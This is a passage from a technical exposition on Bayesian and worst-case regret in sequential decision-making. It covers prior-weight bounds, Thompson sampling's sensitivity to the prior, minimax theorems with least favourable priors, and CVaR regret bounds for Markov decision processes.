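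A weaker conclusion avoids this drawback. If the Bayesian regret is 0.001, environments where the agent's regret exceeds 0.1 can have at most 1 per cent of the prior weight combined, since otherwise they alone would push the average above 0.001. That will reassure someone who trusts the prior, but it doesn't identify which environments those are.

The inequality also lets us derive a regret bound for the Bayes-optimal policy from a bound for another policy. Hutter compared the Bayes-optimal policy with an arbitrary alternative in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). If the alternative has regret of at most B in every environment, its Bayesian regret is also at most B. The Bayes-optimal policy's Bayesian regret is no higher, so its regret in μ is at most B/β(μ), even if nobody has analysed that policy directly.

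Hutter also proves that, when every weight is positive, no policy can do at least as well as the Bayes-optimal one in every environment and better in at least one, because such a policy would have higher expected utility. But the Bayes-optimal agent may forgo a large gain in a low-weight environment to avoid a small loss in a high-weight one. For example, it won't give up 0.01 in an environment of weight 1/2 to gain 1 in an environment of weight 1/1024, since the expected loss is 0.005 and the expected gain is just under 0.001.

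### The theorem for countable classes

Given a policy for each horizon T, Bayesian regret goes to zero as T grows if and only if regret goes to zero in each environment. This holds when the class of environments is countable, the prior gives every environment positive weight, and normalised regret always lies between 0 and 1. A class is countable if one can list its members as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends.

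The forward direction follows from the 1/weight inequality. Each environment's weight β(μ) doesn't change with T, so if L(π, β) goes to zero, L(π, β)/β(μ) does too.

For the other half, suppose regret goes to zero in each environment. Because the weights sum to 1, for any ε > 0 the first finitely many environments on the list have a total weight of at least 1 − ε/2. The remaining environments contribute at most ε/2 to Bayesian regret, whatever the policy does in them, because regret never exceeds 1. Since the first group is finite, regret is below ε/2 in every environment in it once the horizon is long enough. Bayesian regret is then below ε.

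Without the cap on regret, an agent's regret can go to zero in every environment while its Bayesian regret does not. Suppose environment n has weight 1/2ⁿ, and at horizon T the agent has a regret of 2ᵀ in environment T and none in the others. Its regret in environment n is then zero at every horizon except n, but its Bayesian regret is 1 at every horizon.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states the theorem for agents that discount future losses and become increasingly patient, and uses it to show that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class. If such a class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing regret in each environment, so by the theorem the family's Bayesian regret vanishes. Bayes-optimal policies have no more Bayesian regret than this family, so their Bayesian regret vanishes too. By the theorem again, their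 regret vanishes in each environment.

Hutter's paper already contains the same conclusion and applies it to ergodic Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action, and the agent can't get permanently stuck in one part of the environment. Hutter shows that some policy learns this class, so the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

In a countable learnable class, a Bayes-optimal agent that lives long enough is close to optimal in each environment. This partly answers Kosoy's complaint that such an agent need not be optimal in any particular environment. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its class includes environments with irreversible mistakes and is not learnable. The same is true of the agent that never lifts its arm.

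### Why the limit can be far away

The theorem gives no rate that holds for the whole class. In a variant of the earlier password problem, an agent enters one whole string of binary digits per round and earns 1 whenever it matches a fixed password, which may have any finite length. The agent tries the strings in order of length until it finds the password, then keeps entering it. This takes at most about 2 million rounds for a 20-digit password and about 2 trillion for a 40-digit one.

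For any fixed password, the search takes up a shrinking share of the run as the horizon grows, so normalised regret goes to zero and the class is learnable. But at every horizon the agent has left infinitely many passwords untried, and if the correct one is among them, its regret is 1. No policy can avoid this, because an agent can try only finitely many strings in a finite time.

If one-digit passwords now have a total weight of 1/2, two-digit passwords 1/4, and so on, with equal weights for passwords of the same length, then trying shorter passwords first is Bayes-optimal. After about 2 million rounds, the agent's Bayesian regret is roughly 0.00002. It has still earned nothing if the password has more than 20 digits, but those passwords have a combined weight of about one in a million.

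A class with no limit on complexity often has no uniform bound for this reason. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that a countable class is learnable whenever each of its finite subsets is. The proof uses a policy that works for the first n environments on the list and raises n as the horizon grows. The policy may not take an environment far down the list into account until the horizon is very long.

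### Thompson sampling with a poor prior

The factor of 1/weight applies to any policy, but a particular algorithm may do better. Thompson sampling is a popular method for bandit problems. Each round, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best in that environment, and updates its beliefs based on the result.

Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that, with K arms and payoffs between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret over T rounds is at most 14√(TK) for every prior. For some priors, no algorithm can have Bayesian regret below a twentieth of √(TK). With two arms and a million rounds, the upper bound is about 19,800, or 0.02 per round.

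A Bayesian regret bound for Thompson sampling that holds for every prior covers an agent whose prior matches the distribution that selects its environment. It does not by itself give a worst-case bound. A fixed policy's worst-case regret equals its largest Bayesian regret over all priors, but changing the prior in Thompson sampling changes the policy.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied the effect of a poor prior in problems with two actions and two possible models. Let p be the prior weight of the true model. If no single observation can shift the odds too far, regret is at most √(T/p) when p is small and √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1, up to constants. In some problems, regret is that large. Ignoring constants, the bound is √T/10 when p is 0.99 and 10√T when p is 0.01.

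In the bad case, arm 2 pays out half the time under both models. Arm 1 pays out slightly more than half the time under the true model and slightly less under the false one, so only pulling arm 1 provides evidence about which model is true. The agent pulls arm 1 with probability equal to its current belief in the true model. If that belief starts at p, the agent at first pulls arm 1 about once every 1/p rounds.

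If arm 1 is better by Δ, the agent needs roughly 1/Δ² pulls to notice, and so about 1/(pΔ²) rounds. Liu and Li set Δ to 1/√(8pT), which makes this 8T rounds, longer than the whole game. The agent spends most of its time on arm 2 and loses Δ in each of those rounds. With p = 0.01 and a million rounds, Δ is about 0.0035, and an agent that never switched would lose about 3,500. (The lower bound that Liu and Li prove has the same form but a much smaller constant.)

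The agent usually does badly here because it gets too little evidence, rather than because the evidence misleads it. Liu and Li show that if the true model starts with weight p, the expected value of 1 divided by its current weight stays at 1/p however much data arrives. The true model's weight therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

For two models, dividing a good Bayesian bound by p gives almost the same answer, with only an extra logarithmic factor, because a lopsided prior also lowers the Bayesian regret. With many models, the same method gives a bound of order √T/p when p is small. Liu and Li conjecture that the true figure is √(T/p) here too, but they could not prove it. Non-Bayesian methods can also be sensitive to p. The best bound they could get for EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that can start from the same weights, depends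 on p in the same way up to logarithmic factors.

For any fixed p, the per-round bound √(T/p)/T goes to zero as T grows, as the countable-class theorem requires. But at a given horizon T, a prior with p around 1/T makes the total bound proportional to T. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the standard worst-case bounds for Thompson sampling assume diffuse priors, which make the agent explore every arm enough. With a bad enough combination of prior and environment, regret per round may not go to zero.

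An informative prior can also help a lot. Bubeck and Liu consider an agent that knows the average payoff of the better of two arms and the gap Δ between them, but not which arm is which. A version of Thompson sampling that starts from even odds has total regret of at most Δ + 578/Δ in both environments, however long it plays. For a gap of 0.5, this bound is about 1,157.

### Why logarithmic loss is kinder

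A low prior weight can hurt an agent far less if the agent only makes forecasts. Suppose it states a probability for each possible next observation, and its loss is ln(1/q) if it gave probability q to what happens. The loss is 0.69 when q is 1/2 and 6.9 when q is 1/1000. The total loss over a sequence x is ln(1/q(x)), where q(x) is the probability the agent gave to the whole sequence.

A Bayesian forecaster uses the mixture ξ(x) = Σ β(ν) ν(x), the average of all the hypotheses' probabilities. If the true environment is μ, dropping every other term from the sum gives

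ξ(x) ≥ β(μ) μ(x), and therefore ln(1/ξ(x)) − ln(1/μ(x)) ≤ ln(1/β(μ)).

The left side of the second inequality is the mixture's total excess loss compared with a forecaster that knows μ. It never exceeds ln(1/β(μ)), for any sequence of any length. With a weight of 1/1024, the Bayesian loses at most 6.9 more than the informed forecaster, even over a billion rounds. (This is also a standard fact about data compression, to which a later section returns.)

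| Prior weight of the truth | Multiplier on Bayesian regret, any policy | Multiplier on √T, Thompson sampling with two models | Total excess logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1/1024 | 1,024 | 32 | 6.9 |
| 1/2¹⁰⁰ | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹⁵ | 69 |

The bound is so small because the forecaster learns from its losses. By Bayes' rule, the excess loss so far equals the logarithm of the factor by which the true environment's weight has grown. A weight that starts at 1/1,024 can grow by a factor of at most 1,024, because it can't exceed 1.

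The bound is weaker for other kinds of loss. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) showed that for any loss between 0 and 1 per round, the Bayesian's expected excess loss is at most 2 ln(1/w) + 2√(Λ ln(1/w)), where w is the weight of the truth and Λ is the informed forecaster's total expected loss. If w is 1/1024 and Λ is 1,000, the excess is at most about 180. The bound still depends on w only through its logarithm, but the excess can now grow with the length of the run.

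These results assume that the agent's choices don't affect what it observes. When they do, accurate forecasts don't guarantee good choices. The agent that never lifts its arm forecasts its own observations perfectly but may still lose 1 a day forever.

### Bayesians and no-regret learners in a market

An investment decision can work like a forecast. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, analyse a market in which one of several states occurs each round, with fixed probabilities. Each state has an asset that pays 1 if the state occurs and nothing otherwise. To make its wealth grow as fast as possible, an agent should invest 70 per cent of it in the asset for a state with probability 0.7.

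When a state occurs, the ratio of two agents' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the shares they had put on that state. The difference in their log wealth is therefore the difference in their total log losses, apart from what they started with. Easley and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed division of wealth in hindsight. This benchmark is harder to match than an investor who knows only the probabilities, who has an expected regret of about 1/2 when there are two states.

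There is a proof that an agent keeps a positive share of the market in the long run if and only if its cumulative regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the true one meets this condition, even against an investor who knows the probabilities from the start. A no-regret learner, whose average regret goes to zero without any assumption about how the states arise, can still fail to meet it.

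In this market, an agent's relative wealth can shrink toward zero even when its average regret vanishes, because small losses compound. Suppose the Bayesian's regret stays constant while a rival's grows like ln T. The rival's wealth relative to the Bayesian's then shrinks like 1/T. After a million rounds, the rival's average regret is only about 0.000014, but its relative wealth is a millionth of what it was.

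The Bayesian's advantage depends on having the true model among those it considers. If the true model is missing, the Bayesian converges to the nearest model it has, its regret grows in proportion to T, and any no-regret learner eventually takes the whole market. When the nearest model is off by only a small ε, Easley and colleagues estimate that the Bayesian keeps more than half the wealth for up to about 1/ε² rounds against a rival with constant regret, and up to about 1/ε⁴ rounds against one whose regret grows like √T. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are ten thousand and a hundred million rounds.

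In one simulation, the true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, and the Bayesian's closest model was 0.8 and 0.2. The Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time in the first 10,000 rounds, but almost none in the second half of a million-round run. Its no-regret rival had information the Bayesian lacked, because the rival's options included the true model. When both had the true model, the Bayesian drove its rival out.

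Small errors in updating can be just as damaging. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian that randomly gives slightly too much weight to either the new observation or its existing beliefs, with errors that average zero. They prove that its beliefs never settle, however small the errors. This happens because each error rescales all the evidence gathered so far, and a 1 per cent increase followed by a 1 per cent decrease leaves slightly less than before, so old evidence gradually fades. If the agent misjudged only the newest observation, the errors would average out and its beliefs would still converge.

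Some Bayesians also behave much like no-regret learners. A Bayesian with a continuous range of models has regret that grows like ln T, as good no-regret learners do, and like them it loses to a Bayesian whose short list of models contains the truth. One standard no-regret algorithm, with suitable settings, is exactly a Bayesian with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities, so that Bayesian has the algorithm's worst-case guarantee even if the states don't follow fixed probabilities. An agent in this market does better with a short list that happens to contain the truth, but a wider list protects it if the short list would have left the truth out.

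### When every hypothesis has weight zero

If a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, a uniform prior gives each exact value a probability of zero. The 1/weight inequality then gives no useful bound for any particular bias, and the equivalence theorem fails.

For example, suppose an agent watches the coin and chooses each round between an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0. After n tosses, it takes the worthless action if the share of heads is within 1/n^(1/4) of one half. At 10,000 tosses that means within 0.1, while a fair coin's share of heads typically differs from one half by about 0.005. With a fair coin the agent almost always takes the worthless action, so its normalised regret goes to 1. With any other coin it eventually stops taking that action, and its normalised regret goes to zero. Its Bayesian regret also goes to zero, because the prior gives an exactly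 fair coin probability zero.

A Bayes-optimal agent would never behave like this, since the other action always gives a higher reward. But Bayesian methods can also fail when the hypotheses have no structure that lets the agent learn about one from nearby ones. Liu and Li note that with uncountably many unrelated models, Thompson sampling's regret can grow in proportion to T under most of them.

If neighbouring environments are similar, one can use the weight of a neighbourhood in place of the weight of a point. Suppose the policy's regret throughout a neighbourhood N of μ is within δ of its regret in μ. Then N contributes at least β(N) × (R(π, μ) − δ) to Bayesian regret, and so

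R(π, μ) ≤ L(π, β)/β(N) + δ.

N usually has to shrink as the horizon grows, because with more data a policy can react to finer differences. T coin tosses can reveal differences in bias of about 1/√T, so N can be only about that wide, and under a uniform prior its weight is also about 1/√T. In many bandit problems, normalised Bayesian regret falls no faster than 1/√T. Dividing that regret by the weight of N leaves a constant, so the guarantee does not improve as T grows.

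With logarithmic loss, the same shrinkage does little harm. Hutter shows that for a smooth class with d parameters, the expected excess loss after n observations is at most about (d/2) ln n, plus terms that do not grow with n. For a fair coin and a uniform prior, this comes to about 6.7 over a million tosses. Hutter also mentions that zero weights can be avoided by allowing only a countable set of parameter values, such as the rational numbers. Each value can then have positive weight, but the results for countable classes apply only if the true value is in the set.

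### Gaussian processes

The coin-watching agent fails in a single environment, to which the prior assigns probability zero. In Gaussian-process learning, the prior typically assigns probability zero to the whole set of environments that the usual worst-case theorems cover.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A formula called the kernel fixes how strongly nearby values are correlated, and so how smooth the functions tend to be. The kernel also defines a norm, which is larger for rougher functions. The functions with a finite norm form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Worst-case theorems usually assume that the unknown function lies in an RKHS ball, the set of functions whose norm is at most some fixed number.

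A function drawn from the Gaussian process itself almost never meets that assumption. One can write such a function as a sum of fixed components with independent standard normal multipliers z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Its squared RKHS norm is z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + …, and each term averages 1. Commonly used kernels have infinitely many components, so the sum is infinite with probability one, and the whole RKHS ball has prior probability zero.

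Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of bound in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*. Their agent has to learn how a physical system moves from one state to the next. At the start of each episode, it samples one possible law of motion from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for that law until the episode ends. They prove a Bayesian regret bound of order H√(γT), up to logarithmic factors, for episodes of H steps, where γ measures how much information the agent expects its data to provide about the true law.

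The best worst-case bound the paper lists for similar problems is of order Hγ√T, though it is for a different algorithm. If γ grows only logarithmically, the two bounds are nearly the same. For rougher functions, γ grows like a power of T, and the difference matters. The table uses the known growth rates of γ for the Matérn kernels, a common family with adjustable smoothness ν, when state and action have two dimensions each. It leaves out logarithmic factors and treats H as fixed.

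| Smoothness ν | Growth of γ | Bayesian bound, √(γT) | Worst-case form, γ√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/2 | T^0.44 | T^0.72 | T^0.94 |
| 3/2 | T^0.57 | T^0.79 | T^1.07 |
| 1/2 | T^0.80 | T^0.90 | T^1.30 |

The worst-case form is uninformative in the last two rows because regret can't grow faster than T when rewards are bounded. The comparison is rough because the papers define the information term slightly differently. The gap may also be partly due to the proof methods. Flynn and colleagues attribute the extra factor in many earlier bounds to how hard it is to construct tight confidence sets for functions in an RKHS.

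Neither bound implies the other. The Bayesian bound is an average over rough functions, and it would not change if the agent failed completely on every function in the RKHS ball. The worst-case bound covers only functions in the ball. Some earlier work derived Bayesian bounds from worst-case analysis, since a bound that holds for every function also holds on average. But this works only for priors that put all their weight inside the ball, which excludes Gaussian processes.

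Flynn and colleagues tested their agent on a two-dimensional navigation task with four different priors, and its regret grew at close to the predicted rates. They measured Bayesian regret, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would perform with a fixed function from the RKHS ball.

The proof doesn't carry over to a fixed function either. It requires the true law of motion and the law the agent draws to have the same distribution given the data so far. The best achievable score is then the same, on average, under both laws. Flynn and colleagues can therefore replace the unknown optimum with the score that the agent's own policy would get if the sampled law were true, so that regret depends only on how far the sampled law is from the true one. This step fails when the true law is fixed, because the two distributions then differ. One possible repair is to sample from beliefs deliberately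 tilted towards laws that would yield high rewards. But those tilted beliefs no longer form a Gaussian process, and whether the original algorithm has a worst-case bound of order H√(γT) remains open.

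## Is the best worst-case guarantee equal to the hardest average-case problem?

Dividing Bayesian regret by a prior weight gives a poor worst-case bound when the weight is small, and no bound when it is zero. Another way to get from averages to worst cases is to search over priors for the one whose lowest achievable Bayesian regret is highest. Statisticians call this the *least favourable prior*. Under fairly mild conditions, its lowest achievable Bayesian regret equals the minimax regret.

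### A game against nature

Game theorists describe the problem as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called nature. The agent chooses a policy π to minimize its Bayesian regret L(π, β), and nature chooses a prior β to maximize it. The result can depend on who commits first.

If the agent commits first, nature puts all its weight on the environment where the agent's policy does worst, so the best the agent can achieve is the minimax regret. If nature commits first, the agent plays a Bayes-optimal policy for the prior it sees. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

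max_β min_π L(π, β) ≤ min_π max_β L(π, β).

The left side is the Bayesian regret when nature commits first, and the right side is the minimax regret. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which they are equal.

The two values can differ if the agent can't randomise. With only actions A and B from the earlier A/B/S example, nature's hardest prior gives the two environments even odds, so either action has a Bayesian regret of 0.5. But each action has a worst-case regret of 1, and only choosing between them with a fair coin lowers that to 0.5. The coin closes the gap because nature knows that the agent will flip it but not how it will land.

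Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the equality generally fails when the agent must use a deterministic policy, as it fails in this example. An agent that knows the prior never needs to randomise, so the coin helps only because the agent commits before nature does.

### The theorem

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) proved the equality for a broad family of repeated problems. The agent has k actions and plays n rounds. Before the first round, an adversary secretly chooses an outcome for each round. The outcome and the agent's action determine a signal, which the agent sees, and a loss between 0 and 1, which it does not see directly. In a bandit problem, the signal is the loss from the action the agent took. In a variant called cops and robbers, the signal is the loss of every action except the one the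 agent took.

An environment here is a sequence of outcomes, and regret is the agent's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. (An agent that switches actions at the right moments can beat that benchmark, so regret can be negative in this setting.) The theorem is

min_π max_μ R(π, μ) = max_β min_π L(π, β).

The theorem requires the number of actions to be finite, but outcomes and signals can come from any set. Nature's priors are finitely supported, meaning that each divides its weight among a finite number of environments. Bayesian regret is then a finite sum, which avoids the question of whether an average over infinitely many environments is well defined.

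The A/B/S example is a one-round case. If environment 1 has probability p, the Bayesian regret is 1 − p for A, p for B and 0.4 for S, so the lowest Bayesian regret the agent can achieve is min(p, 1 − p, 0.4).

| p | Least Bayesian regret | Bayes-optimal action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | B or S |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | S |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | A or S |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | A |

The maximum is 0.4, which is also the minimax regret. Every prior with p between 0.4 and 0.6 is least favourable.

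### How the proof works

The proof starts by rewriting randomised policies. An agent that flips a coin in every round could instead flip all its coins before the game and then follow the deterministic policy they select. A randomised policy is therefore equivalent to a mixture, meaning a probability distribution over deterministic policies. If a mixture σ gives weight σ(d) to the deterministic policy d, then

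L(σ, β) = Σ σ(d) β(μ) R(d, μ), summing over every d and μ.

This is linear in the agent's weights when nature's are fixed, and linear in nature's weights when the agent's are fixed.

With finitely many signals, there are only finitely many deterministic policies. In a game with two actions, two signals and three rounds, for example, a deterministic policy specifies one action for the start, one for each of the two possible first signals, and one for each of the four possible pairs of signals. These seven choices give 2⁷ = 128 policies. If the number of environments is also finite, the equality follows from von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which covers every two-player game with a finite table of gains and losses.

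Lattimore and Szepesvári also allow infinitely many signals, so there can be infinitely many deterministic policies. A sequence of better and better mixtures might then not approach any mixture, but this cannot happen if the set of mixtures is compact. A deterministic policy chooses one of k actions at each possible history. By Tychonoff's theorem, the set of all such policies is compact however many histories there are, which makes the set of mixtures compact too.

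Regret is also continuous, because in any one environment it depends on what the agent does at most n histories. These properties satisfy the conditions of a theorem Maurice Sion published in 1958. If the payoff is linear and continuous in each player's choice, and at least one player chooses from a compact convex set, the order of play doesn't change the result.

### Infinitely many actions

The equality can fail when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose that nature and the agent each pick a whole number, and the agent gets 1 if its number is at least as large as nature's and 0 otherwise. Under any prior, the agent can bring its Bayesian regret as close to zero as it likes by picking a large enough number. But for any policy, even a randomised one, nature can pick a number so large that the agent almost certainly loses, so the minimax regret is 1, the highest possible value.

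The equality can also hold with infinitely many actions, even when there is no hardest prior. In the earlier problem where an agent enters a whole password each round, the minimax regret per round is 1. A uniform prior over passwords forces a Bayesian regret per round that approaches 1 as the passwords get longer. No prior forces exactly 1, because the agent can enter the likeliest password every round.

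Sion's theorem requires only one player to choose from a compact set, and that player can be nature. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) used this in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* to prove the equality for Markov decision processes (MDPs) with continuous states and actions. They assume that the environments form a compact set, and that each policy's regret is bounded and varies continuously with the environment. The game with whole numbers doesn't meet the first assumption, because its set of environments is unbounded.

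Many ordinary learning problems meet the theorem's conditions. One example is the class of all MDPs with a given finite number of states and actions, known rewards and a fixed horizon. The possible transition probabilities form a compact set, and a policy's expected reward is a polynomial in those probabilities, so its regret varies continuously with them.

### Why the hardest prior doesn't identify the minimax policy

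At p = 0.4 in the A/B/S example, B and S both have a Bayesian regret of 0.4, so both are Bayes-optimal for a least favourable prior. But B has a regret of 1 in environment 1, while S has a regret of 0.4 in both environments. An agent that knows a least favourable prior and correctly maximises expected utility could therefore still choose B, which has the highest worst-case regret in the table.

The converse does hold. A minimax policy's regret is no higher than the minimax regret in any environment, so its average under a least favourable prior is no higher either. By the theorem, no policy has a lower average under that prior. Every minimax policy is therefore Bayes-optimal for every least favourable prior. (The complete class theorem, which a later section covers, is a more general result of this kind.)

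The least favourable prior doesn't determine how to break ties between Bayes-optimal policies. At p = 0.5, S is the only Bayes-optimal action, so that prior identifies the minimax policy. But with only A and B available, the only least favourable prior is even odds, and every policy is Bayes-optimal for it. Only choosing between A and B with a fair coin is minimax, because it equalises the regret in the two environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that with finitely many policies, a minimax policy may have to be a mixture of several that tie under the least favourable prior.

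### Worst-case priors for Markov decision processes

In *Priors and uncertainty in reinforcement learning*, Jorge (2023) remarks that an algorithm's performance often depends on its prior, but that researchers haven't studied the choice of prior much. The Kleine Buening group, which includes Jorge, proposes using the worst-case prior when there is no better basis for choosing one. They prove that the order in which the policy and the prior are chosen doesn't matter, for both expected utility and Bayesian regret, given a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a finite horizon.

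The two are not equal if the agent's benchmark is the Bayes-optimal policy instead of the oracle. The agent's score is then U*(β) − U(π, β), the avoidable part of its Bayesian regret. If nature commits first, the agent plays the Bayes-optimal policy and its avoidable regret is zero. If the agent commits first, nature can put all its weight on one environment, where the Bayes-optimal policy is the same as the oracle's, so the lowest regret the agent can guarantee is the ordinary minimax regret. In the A/B/S example, the two orders of play give 0 and 0.4. Such a gap exists whenever two environments in the class share no optimal policy.

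The proof fails here because avoidable regret is not linear in the prior. For action S, it is 0.4 at p = 0 and p = 1 but zero at p = 0.5. Uncertainty about the environment makes the benchmark easier to match, so nature can cause more avoidable regret by choosing one environment than by mixing the two.

Researchers usually have to search for worst-case priors numerically. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) extended results from bandit theory to do this for MDPs. Kleine Buening and colleagues use two other methods. The first alternates between adjusting the policy to lower its regret and adjusting the prior to raise it. The second finds the Bayes-optimal policy for a trial prior and uses it to rule out priors that can't be the worst case. Each round of the second method removes at least a third of the remaining priors with high probability, so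 20 rounds leave at most about 0.03 per cent of the original set.

The first experiment involved two slot machines that either win or lose, and an agent that values each round's reward at 0.9 times the previous round's. The worst prior for each machine's chance of winning was approximately a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1). The prior was the same for both machines, so the agent had no initial reason to prefer either. With more machines or a more patient agent, both parameters rose, which moved weight back towards even odds of winning.

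The second experiment used randomly generated MDPs. In a task with two MDPs and five steps, two deterministic policies tied under the hardest prior, and the minimax policy had the same regret whatever the prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues also generated five sets of 16 MDPs and compared the minimax policy with the best policy for a uniform prior. The minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret, but it has the lowest by definition, so the experiment could only measure the size of the advantage.

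The third experiment used an infinite class of MDPs with five states, two actions and a horizon of 1,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues could not compute the exact minimax policy, so they approximated it and compared it with policies trained for the uniform prior and for the worst prior they had found. They evaluated all three policies under six priors: the uniform prior, the worst prior, two blends of those, a roughly uniform prior over deterministic MDPs, and a prior with all its weight on a standard test problem. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust over the six as a whole, although this was not guaranteed.

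The game in that experiment might not have a value. Nature could choose only Dirichlet priors, a convenient family for unknown transition probabilities, and a mixture of two Dirichlet priors is usually not a Dirichlet prior. The theorem in Bongole and colleagues' 2024 paper applies when nature can choose any prior over the class, so it doesn't show whether this game has a value.

### What the equality leaves out

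The theorem proves that a good policy exists but doesn't identify it. If the equality holds and, for every prior, some policy has a Bayesian regret of at most B, then a single policy has a worst-case regret of at most B, or as close to B as one likes. Bubeck and Liu's bound for Thompson sampling holds for every prior, and bandits with win-or-lose payoffs meet the 2024 theorem's conditions, so some policy for them has a worst-case regret of essentially the same size. That policy need not be Thompson sampling with any prior we could name. Lattimore and Szepesvári likewise describe their results as existential, including the √(2kn) bandit bound derived in the next section.

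Finding the policy can take a lot of computation. Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound on the number of steps for the method that alternates between policy and prior grows with at least the tenth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by about a thousand. Even after that many steps, the method is only guaranteed to reach a policy that small adjustments would barely improve.

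The least favourable prior is also not a sensible belief about the world, because it depends on what the agent can do. Suppose we extend the A/B/S example with the earlier action D, whose payoff is 0 in environment 1 and 2 in environment 2. The least favourable priors were those with p between 0.4 and 0.6, but with D the only one has p = 2/3. Having another option is no evidence that environment 1 is more likely. The slot machines have the same problem, because a more patient agent would have a different least favourable prior for the same machines.

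Action D also shows that reducing worst-case regret can increase average regret. An agent with a uniform prior now plays D, which has a regret of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. The minimax agent plays D two thirds of the time and A one third of the time, and has a regret of 2/3 in both environments. Its worst-case regret is therefore 2/3 instead of 1, but if the environments are equally likely, its average regret is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

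The equality also gives no guarantee for an agent that uses its own prior. If that prior leads the agent to play A in the original example, the agent has a much higher worst-case regret than it would under a different policy.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, make a similar argument about agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Developers often train such an agent with a uniform mix of partners, which optimises its performance only for that mix. A policy that maximises the lowest expected utility over all mixes guarantees at least that utility under every mix. In experiments that included a cooperative cooking task, Villin and colleagues found their approach more robust than training with a uniform mix. The theoretical guarantee covers only teams of training partners and copies of the agent, so the agent could still perform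 poorly with a new kind of partner.

A minimax policy can also have avoidable regret in easy environments. Suppose the agent can see whether it faces the A/B/S problem or an easy problem, in which one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.7. A policy that plays S in the first problem and takes 0.7 in the second has a worst-case regret of 0.4, so it is minimax, even though it could have had zero regret in the easy problem. Every least favourable prior puts no weight on the easy problem, so an agent trained on such a prior never encounters it in training.

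*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this weakness regret stagnation and describes how it occurs in mazes. The paper proposes keeping the minimax behaviour wherever the agent could be in one of the hardest environments, minimising the worst-case regret over the other environments, and repeating this on smaller and smaller sets. In the example, the agent would still play S in the hard problem but take the full 1 in the easy one.

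### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Someone who cares about bad outcomes, but not only about the single worst environment, can average regret over the worst part of the distribution. The *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) of regret at level α is the average regret in the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average. In the A/B/S example with p = 0.9, A has a regret of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while S always has a regret of 0.4.

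| α | Outcomes in the average | CVaR of A | CVaR of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | Worst half | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | Worst quarter | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | Worst tenth | 1 | 0.4 |

An agent that minimises this measure prefers A when α is below 0.75 and S when it is above.

*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) studies this measure for agents that learn over many episodes. Each outcome in the average is a complete run, including one draw of an MDP from the prior, every random transition in that MDP, and every random choice the algorithm makes. The worst outcomes can therefore be unlucky runs in an ordinary environment as well as typical runs in a hard one. CVaR can exceed worst-case regret when α is close to 1, because worst-case regret averages over the luck within each environment.

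They then take the prior that makes the lowest achievable CVaR as large as possible. For m states, k actions, H steps per episode and N episodes, with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that this value is at most

30HΛ√(mkN) + 2,500H²m²kΛ² + 4√(H³NΛ) + 1, where Λ = ln(5mkH³N²/(1 − α)).

The proof uses an existing algorithm that has no prior. In every MDP of the class, its regret stays below a known threshold except with a small probability δ, so the same is true when averaging over any prior. The runs above the threshold add at most HNδ/(1 − α) to the CVaR, which equals 1 when δ is set to (1 − α)/(HN).

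For α above 3/4, the value is at least the smaller of (H − 1)N/8 and

((H − 1)/(2√6)) × √(kN ln(1/(4(1 − α)))).

This bound comes from a small family of MDPs with a start state, a good state and a bad state. The agent's first action sends it to the good or bad state, where it stays for the rest of the episode. One action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to the good state, and the prior is uniform over which action that is. At most one action can be taken in more than half of the episodes, so until the evidence distinguishes the actions, the agent has high regret for most possible choices of the better action. Bongole and colleagues make that action's advantage small enough that these high-regret runs make up the worst 1 − α fraction of runs.

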